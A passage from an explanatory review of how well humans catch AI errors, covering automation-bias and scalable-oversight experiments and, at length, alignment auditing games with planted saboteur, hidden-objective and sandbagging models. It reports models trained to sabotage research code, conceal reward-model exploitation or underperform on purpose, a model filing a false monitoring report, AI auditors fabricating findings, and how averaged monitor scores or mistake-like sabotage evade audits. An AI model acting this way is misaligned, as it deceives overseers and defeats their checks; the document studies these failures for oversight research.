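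The same people could therefore catch about 80% or about 30% of the errors, depending on which ones the tester chose. The agents that reviewed code also struggled to find bugs that required outside knowledge.

### The source of an error and the organisation of the checking

The Greek experiment isolates the effect of an error's stated source. The work, the checklist and the wrong mark were the same under both labels, so any difference beyond chance must come from what teachers believed about the grader. Effort can't explain the difference, because all teachers had to enter a mark whether or not they agreed with the 5. Since everyone followed the same procedure, the experiment can't show whether a different one would have led to better corrections.

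In the emissions experiment, every suggestion carried an AI label, so comparing the groups shows only the effect of how the checking was organised. People who had to type a value caught fewer errors than people who didn't, but they might have done the same with figures from a human assistant. The sceptics may distrust figures from any source, not only from a machine. Neither experiment therefore settles whether automation bias, meaning special trust in machines, explains most of the errors that people miss.

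Organisations can act more easily on the second kind of result. They can redesign a form in an afternoon, but staff usually know which output comes from an AI, and hiding the source would cause other problems. The label effect is more useful as a warning about evidence. A school can't assume that teachers who reliably correct each other's harsh marks will correct an AI's equally well.

One experiment could combine the designs to test both influences. Testers would label each figure as the work of an AI or a colleague, and independently vary whether reviewers must supply the correct value when they flag an error. If the AI label increased missed errors only when reviewers had to supply the value, a form that let them flag errors without correcting them might be enough. If the label increased missed errors in both conditions, the organisation would have to address what reviewers believe about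 the AI.

Such an experiment would also need people who see no suggestion at all. Beck and colleagues regret not having such a group, and the Greek experiment had none. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, got a baseline from each of 372 Danish primary care physicians by asking for decisions about possible urinary infections before and after showing them a diagnostic signal. They labelled the signal as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test.

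The Greek team's follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), adds a separate control group. The researchers plan to have 500 teachers grade without AI, 500 see a suggested mark, and 500 see the mark with a brief rationale. Some of the suggestions are correct this time, so they can also measure how often teachers reject good advice.

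## Whether the pair does better than the model or the person alone

To find out whether an organisation should keep its reviewer, or give its staff a model in the first place, testers have to compare the pair's score with what other arrangements would have scored. The catch rate isn't enough, because a reviewer who catches most of the errors can still lower the overall accuracy by rejecting correct work, as the example with 1,000 items showed.

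### What to compare the pair with

An organisation deciding whether to introduce a tool needs the score of the person alone, which the trials in Pakistan lacked. A company considering whether to automate a task completely needs the score of the model alone. An organisation that already uses a model and wants to know what its reviewer contributes needs the deference baseline, which is the score the reviewer would get by accepting every answer the model gives.

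When the reviewer sees the answers the model would normally give, the model's own score equals the deference baseline, which is the score for accepting every answer. Planting errors makes the two scores differ. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, accepting every figure would have scored 43%, regardless of how well a real model reads such tables, and the participants easily beat this baseline. If 98% of the figures had been right, they would almost certainly have scored below it. Planting many errors therefore makes reviewers look more useful in this comparison than they would be at work.

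When most answers are right, the deference baseline is hard to beat, and matching it proves very little. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right. A reviewer who rejects an answer picks the other option, so each rejection either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught, of 25 | Right answers rejected, of 75 | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
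| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Objects now and then | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| Objects often | 20 | 20 | 75% |

One of these reviewers caught none of the errors and another caught 80%, but their scores are identical. To tell them apart, testers have to report accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the pair's score on such questions is:

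score = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The pair is right more often than the model alone only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *a* is the model's accuracy. The catch rate must be more than 3 times the false alarm rate if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times if it is right 95% of the time. At 98%, even a reviewer who caught every error would have to reject fewer than about 2% of the right answers. This rule treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad.

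### An early success and its reanalysis

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model did better than either the model or the people alone. They looked for tasks that specialists can do but that unaided lay people and the models of the time could not. This puts the participants in the position that people may one day be in with more capable models, while specialists can still mark the results. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the specialists'.

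Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about long stories, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading a story in full. On both tests, people with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. The researchers called open-ended chat a trivial strategy and were encouraged that even this worked.

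Three years later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts to see how the participants had done it. On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Longer conversations might have led to better answers if people had been cross-examining the model and exposing its weak points, as Bowman and colleagues had suggested.

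Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This can work well. In an invented example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 55. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they get the 40 the person knows and 45 of the other 60, for a score of 85.

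This pair beats the person by 30 points and the model by 10, although the person never judged whether the model's answers were sound. The person would appear to catch 40% of the model's errors, because 10 of the 25 were on questions the person could already answer. If the model's accuracy rose to 95%, the pair would score 97%, only 2 points more than the model alone. The pair's advantage over the model comes entirely from what the person knows and the model does not, so it shrinks as models learn more.

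Many physicians and engineers do know such things, so this is no objection to using them as reviewers. But it is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant to work when the model knows more than the reviewer.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people use, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories and conversation length made no difference. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy probably accounts for part of the improvement on MMLU.

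### Questions the reviewer can't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got exactly three quarters right, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

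In the first experiment, 192 paid online participants answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and gave a final answer with a probability. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. The instructions included the cross-examination techniques that had seemed to help in 2022.

In the second, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers.

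| | Chat experiment | Online research experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% (first guess) | 73% (ten people with web search) |
| Model alone, and deference baseline | 75% | 75% |
| Person and model | 69% | 74% |
| Person and model, with arguments or points to check | 73% | 73% |

No group beat the deference baseline. In the chat experiment, people without the arguments did significantly worse than they would have by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. They still scored well above their own first guesses, so a study without this baseline could have reported the same result as a success.

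#### Where the model was right and where it was wrong

Each of the 192 participants in the chat experiment had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Their overall score of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right, which is a false alarm rate of about 18%. Their catch rate was therefore about twice their false alarm rate, but it had to be more than three times as high to beat a model that is right 75% of the time.

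Even 37.5% overstates how often participants exposed a mistake. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind that figure, they found 20 in which the model had supported the correct option during the chat, despite picking the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, participants seemed to have been lucky, already known the answer, broken the rules or entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the 192 chances, a participant drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the right answer from what it said. This method would do little against a model that is consistently wrong, because it depends on the model contradicting itself.

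Reading arguments for both options helped on the questions the model got wrong and did not clearly hurt accuracy on the others. If the whole four-point difference between the groups came from the questions the model got wrong, the arguments raised the catch rate from about 30% to about 45%. But this comparison was exploratory, and the overall difference was not significant. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

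The points to check made no significant difference in the online research experiment. Among the first group of participants, those who had them did slightly worse than those who didn't. That gap disappeared among later participants, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Specialists reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

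Since both groups scored almost exactly 75%, they must have rejected about as many correct answers as they corrected errors. There may not have been many of either. The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 12 among the ten people who worked without it, as we would expect if most people who saw the model's answers kept them. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the model's answers, and two others scored lower than nearly all of the 106.

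#### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the online research experiment gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it, and after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who earned a bonus for correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. In the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), they quote a participant who found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A long answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who confirms a few of them may feel reassured about the conclusion without having tested it.

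The questions themselves might be part of the cause, because a layperson who searches for 20 minutes on a point of evidence law may find more material that supports the wrong option. A larger group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers could show whether this happens, but ten people are too few. Either way, an organisation can't assume that an error is less likely because a reviewer has researched the answer and feels sure.

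Both models date from 2023, and the reviewers were laypeople choosing between two options. Recchia and colleagues caution that results might improve with specialist reviewers or better methods, such as a longer debate between models.

### Better on average, worse when the model is wrong

The chat experiment compared people's final answers with their own first guesses. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used a separate group without AI, which lets us measure how much a model's wrong answers harm people who might have been right without it. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and give planted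 wrong answers to others.

Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

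With a gain of 25 points when the chatbot is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, access to it raises the average score as long as its accuracy *a* is above 37.5% (25*a* > 15(1 − *a*)). At 90% accuracy, people would score 21 points higher on average with the chatbot than without it. A test that reported only this average would make the pair look excellent, even though the person had become worse at guarding against the model's errors.

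Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." The term may be too harsh for some of what they observed, since following a source that is usually right can be sensible when checking takes a lot of effort. But unaided people solved more of these puzzles than people with a faulty chatbot did, so at least some participants gave up an answer they could have found themselves. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had led them to wrong answers. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback after each puzzle improved performance but did not remove the pattern. People who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or took less pleasure in hard thinking were more likely to follow the chatbot.

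### Results across many experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to the summary by Recchia and colleagues, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. It tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to gain when the task was to create something. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

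Catching errors mostly involves making decisions, and models are now better than people at many tasks, so these results suggest that a typical reviewer will lower the average score. But comparing the pair with the better of its two members is a demanding test, and a pair can fail it while still doing much better than the person would alone. The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and many tested systems that differ greatly from today's language models. Those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The tasks also varied so much that the average poorly predicts the result for any one of them.

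### Teams that checked published research

A more recent experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), measured error detection directly among people who knew the field. The organisers randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams to check published studies in economics, political science and psychology. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for errors, and suggest further tests of the findings. The errors were already in the studies rather than planted, and included some that the organisers had found earlier but not disclosed.

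Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the AI-led teams could not read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT, so these teams are an approximate test of the model alone.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
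| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A major error was one that could affect the conclusions of the study being checked, such as a mistake in one of the main variables. AI-assisted teams found somewhat more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that AI-assisted teams reported more errors that weren't real.

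The AI-assisted teams did much better than the AI-led teams, but they did no measurably better than the human-only teams and possibly did worse. Without the human-only teams, the study could not have shown whether the model helped people. The CriticGPT study found nearly the opposite, since its teams of people and the model listed bugs more comprehensively than people alone but no more comprehensively than the model alone.

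It is unclear why assisted teams missed more major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less responsible when sharing the work with an AI, or that people working without one may have tried harder to prove themselves. Assisted teams may also have spent their time on small points from ChatGPT. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all other groups, which may account for much of the human-only advantage. In later interviews, members of assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times showed no significant difference.

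The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the scores of the AI-led teams are weak evidence about current models, which can run code and work through a large project by themselves. Repeating this experiment could show whether today's models would still distract skilled people from major errors.

### Dividing the cases between people and the model

A pair can also do better than either member alone without the person reviewing the model's answers, if each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and more than 420 online participants. On 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of a few participants was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly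 between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

The researchers gave a question to people when the model seemed unsure. The best version of this method scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, a gain far too small for this study to distinguish from chance. The model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on questions about detecting deception, its confidence didn't help predict whether it was right.

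Assistance helped more on the questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. That is slightly above the model's 37.7%, but on 122 questions the difference is less than one question. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the model got right, although these made up little more than a third of the total. People tended to choose the suggestion listed first and discount the second even when it was correct.

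Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people only the parts where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, which divide easily into separate details to look up, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The method failed completely at detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was being deceptive.

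Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a precise rule for dividing the cases. Suppose a model judges a statement to have a probability *x* of being true, and that these probabilities are reliable, so that 90% of the statements rated 0.9 are in fact true. Following the model then gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person gets it right after seeing *x*. A case should go to a person only if:

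*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

For example, if people are right 88% of the time on statements the model rates 0.95, automating those decisions gains 7 points. If they are right 70% of the time on statements rated 0.6, handing those over gains 10. (These values of *V* are invented.)

Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V* by having online participants check factual claims with ratings from GPT-4o, and then tested five ways of dividing the work. Their forecasts of accuracy were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best policy automated the cases where the model was confident and gave the rest to people along with the model's rating. Leaving out the rating made almost no difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the model and people.

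People in this experiment followed the model too little. When it was confident, they would have done better to accept its rating, but they gave too much weight to their own findings. Recchia's participants, by contrast, became more confident in wrong answers. These results are compatible, because a reviewer who can't tell which answers are wrong will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, and do worse than the deference baseline on both counts.

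Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would give people far fewer claims than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide every claim. The estimate involved no new participants and assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from.

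The rule works only as well as the model's probabilities. If the model is confidently wrong about one kind of case, as GPT-5-mini was about deception, those cases go through without human review. An organisation that divides its work this way can test whether anyone would notice such mistakes by planting errors in the cases the model rates as safe and having people check a random sample of those cases.

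## Models trained to misbehave and hidden among normal ones in alignment audits

The planted flaw can also be a whole model. Before releasing a model, a developer may carry out an alignment audit, which Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* defines as a systematic investigation of tendencies such as flattery and hidden goals. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret because the auditors may have missed something. To find out how much auditors miss, researchers train a model to have a particular fault and give it to auditors who aren't told what it is. They call this an auditing game.

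Anthropic has a practical reason to test its auditors. It uses Claude models to write research code, produce training data and monitor other AI agents, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation of models less safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the risk from such sabotage is very low and cite the company's audits as part of the evidence.

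### Anthropic's audit of five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of the company's internal work. Two were benign. The researchers used tasks from the company's real internal work to train the other three to sabotage Anthropic. One learned from examples of blatant sabotage, such as deleting test files, and the other two learned from mostly subtler examples.

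All three saboteurs sometimes unmistakably sabotaged internal coding tasks, while the benign models never did. The saboteurs did much less damage on most other work, so an audit without realistic Anthropic tasks could easily have missed them.

The audit began with Petri, an automated agent that puts a model into many simulated situations and scores its behaviour. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. It also wrote a summary report on each model and calculated average scores for categories such as unprompted sabotage of Anthropic.

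Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge whether each model was a saboteur or benign. Bowman knew what kind of fault to look for, but not which models had it. Reading every transcript would have left less than four seconds for each, so Bowman had to choose which to open.

Bowman gave the saboteurs a ">97% chance that they're trying to sabotage us" and would have tried hard to block their broad deployment. Bowman gave both benign models less than 50%. Together, the person and the agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The benign models did raise some suspicion. In one transcript, a benign model that was supposed to be monitoring for problems gave a clearly false report, which auditors would have followed up in a real audit.

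Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if the guesser knew that exactly three were saboteurs. Luck is an unlikely explanation because Bowman found several concrete examples of sabotage by each saboteur. But catching three out of three is still compatible with a true catch rate well below 100%.

#### What the agent found and what the person added

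Petri's reports and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The other two models' transcripts also contained clear sabotage, and even statements that the model intended it. Petri's notes on individual transcripts nearly always mentioned this, but its overall summaries did not, and the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those with high scores for bizarre behaviour.

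Averaging scores across transcripts can hide sabotage. Suppose a model has 400 transcripts with an average score of 2 out of 10. If four of them showed blatant sabotage and scored 10 instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.08. A benign model that often behaves a little oddly could easily have a higher average.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit needed a human. That is true of the audit they ran, but Bowman's main contribution was to read the most suspicious transcripts first, and another model might have done that too. The experiment did not compare Bowman with a second model reading the same transcripts, or with a person working without Petri.

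The benign models also made Petri's task harder, because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs and the two benign models would have stood out by their average scores. A rule based on that comparison could therefore have produced two false alarms.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compares people with and without AI assistance, though without planted models. On average, its 71 auditors got a model to fail in 4.0% of their attempts without assistance and 14.2% with it. Thirty-five of them never succeeded, with or without it. These percentages measure how often an attempt succeeded, not the share of a model's faults that the auditors found.

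#### A test with overt saboteurs

The main limitation is that Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to hide their behaviour from auditors. These models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to catch them. An audit that failed this test would be of little use, but passing it doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hid its behaviour.

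Treutlein and colleagues expect auditors to have much more difficulty with a model whose harmful actions all look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would prove that the harm was deliberate, so auditors would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. The researchers have not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

### Games in which the fault was hidden

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier game that did use a model trained to conceal its fault. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Anthropic taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all fictional, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then trained the model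 to exploit these biases and not to reveal this when asked.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had a sample of its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

Better access is a plausible reason for the difference, but the game is weak evidence for it. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also included no normal model, so it could not show whether the successful teams would have found an equally convincing "hidden objective" in one.

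In the UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another team of three or four people audited them. Two of the models were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

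The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, but that model was a sandbagger.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example raised one sandbagger's scores sharply, which exposed it. The auditors also cleared one of the benign models, but they became less suspicious of the sandbagger they had caught before and now missed it. They had two correct verdicts instead of one, but still caught only one of the two sandbaggers.

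| Audit | Auditors' time | Planted models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A few days | 1 model, caught by 3 of 4 teams | No benign models |
| AI Security Institute, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| AI Security Institute, second phase | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 2 hours, after Petri's run | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

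In the first phase, the British auditors had an average of 32 person-hours per model, compared with 24 minutes for Bowman. They still did far worse, probably because the other team had designed its models to defeat them. The games also differed in the kind of fault, the auditors and the tools, so the table is not a ranking of the two organisations' auditors.

The British auditors ran out of time for some checks. According to Taylor and colleagues, these checks would probably have exposed the second sandbagger and cleared another benign model. But they judged this after the answers were known, and they warn that success at that point is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. The auditors may also have exaggerated their confidence, since they could win only by giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90%.

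The two games that tried different levels of access both suggest that access affects what auditors can catch. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the most promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get. A company's own audit may therefore catch faults that an independent one would miss, and a catch rate measured with full access would overstate what auditors can catch when they can only exchange messages with the model.

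### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic points out that people are poorly suited to repeated auditing games because they can't replay a game once they know the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts for a large sample. An AI agent can start afresh as often as the testers like. Anthropic's agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

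In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues created 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts.

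This agent also had trouble using evidence. Some tools produced clear signs of the planted behaviour, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Giving it Petri's transcripts and summaries lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect depended on the behaviour. The agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

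All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so an agent that always suspected something would not have been penalised for it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded AI auditors for alarming findings or for identifying planted behaviours, and the auditors learned to manufacture findings or assert conclusions they had not established. Rewards were harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one separately, but the researchers still needed to include benign models in training to keep false alarms rare. A human auditor whose reputation depends on finding something may face a similar temptation.

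### How planted models differ from planted bugs

Planted models, like planted bugs, have the advantage that the testers know the right answer. But the three human games in the table had only six planted models between them, while CRBugBench, the code-review benchmark, has 1,000 faulty changes. A planted model can take a lot of work to create. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger told VentureBeat that creating the one for the 2025 game was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

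Planting sabotage in a model's work takes fewer resources than training a new model. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, people had two hours to examine a research project with the help of an audit written by GPT-5.2. They would have rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model working alone reached 77%. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave researchers about 90 minutes for each record of an experiment and did not tell them whether it contained sabotage. Such tests can include many more items than tests that require training new models, but the auditors are given the evidence at the start.

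Auditors of a model have to produce the evidence themselves. A code reviewer has a limited amount of text to read, and the bug is somewhere in it or in its effects on the rest of the program. A model can receive endless different inputs and may misbehave on very few of them. An audit therefore succeeds only if the auditors create a situation that brings out the fault and then notice what happened:

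P(catch) = P(fault appears) × P(auditors notice it, given that it appears)

If a model sabotages 1% of a certain kind of task, independently each time, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* such tasks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 tasks and 95% for 300. The chance is zero if the audit includes no tasks of that kind, however many others it includes. In the January 2026 audit, Petri elicited sabotage from all three models, but its summaries and averages showed it for only one. Anthropic could not have learned from a single catch rate whether eliciting the sabotage or reporting it needed work.

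As with planted bugs, the way testers create the fault affects how easily auditors find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the 2025 model on a different base. One questioning technique had drawn out relevant information in 11.4% of samples from the original model but drew out almost none from the copy. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. Among those with a gender bias, the auditing tools revealed less about the bias in models that had kept more of their original conversational quality.

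*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. According to Taylor and colleagues, faults that researchers train into a model directly may be harder to detect than accidental ones, partly because a model that had worked out for itself how to misbehave might reveal this in its reasoning. In the January audit, by contrast, the planted behaviour may have been easier to detect, because some of the incriminating statements may have been a by-product of the training method, and a naturally misaligned model might never make them.

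## Planted tests in live work: airport screening and data protection audits

In most of the experiments described so far, participants knew they were in a study. Airports, by contrast, have long planted threats in screeners' ordinary work. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb, so airports can't rely on real threats to test whether screeners would notice one. These tests involve no language models, but clearing one bag after another is much like approving a model's output.

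### Threat image projection

Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again without the inserted picture; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each fictional threat.

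Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. A planted image appeared in 2.9% of bag images. The average catch rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and rose over the four years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at a European airport.

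The rise may have come from training, from screeners recognising the pictures, or from both, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two. The average screener saw 345 planted images in half a year. At that rate, someone who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,800, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year, but that screener would still have seen many of them more than once.

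Some planted images also look fake. For the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. Screeners could score well by spotting pasted pictures instead of weapons. A tester who alters a model's text by hand could leave similar clues.

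#### How many planted images a fair score needs

EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate on planted images falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues therefore examined the reliability of these scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. When the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. That is enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener.

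A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts how reliability grows with more images:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the current reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many images. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82, and it takes almost 390 to reach 0.9. As catch rates rose, screeners differed less and became harder to rank. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

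Few office reviewers would see that many planted errors. Someone who checks 1,000 documents in six months, with errors planted in 2.9% of them, would see 29. If reviewers differed as much as these screeners did at first, the reliability would be about 0.4. An organisation could pool such results to estimate how well a whole team performs, but it shouldn't discipline anyone because of them.

The airport's data also contain no usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for good reasons unrelated to weapons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system counted all rejections together.

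### Real objects at the checkpoint

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited object past the screeners. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' results on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, all with the object hidden in baggage. Screeners caught 79% of these objects, a lower rate than for the planted images.

Screeners who caught more planted images also tended to do better on covert tests. A catch rate one standard deviation higher for planted images was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. For a screener who would otherwise catch 79% of the objects in covert tests, that means catching about 85%. The software's scores can therefore help identify stronger and weaker screeners, but a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

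The 79% catch rate also depended on the mix of tests, not just on the screeners. The odds of catching an object in the most complex tests were about one eighth of the odds in the simplest.

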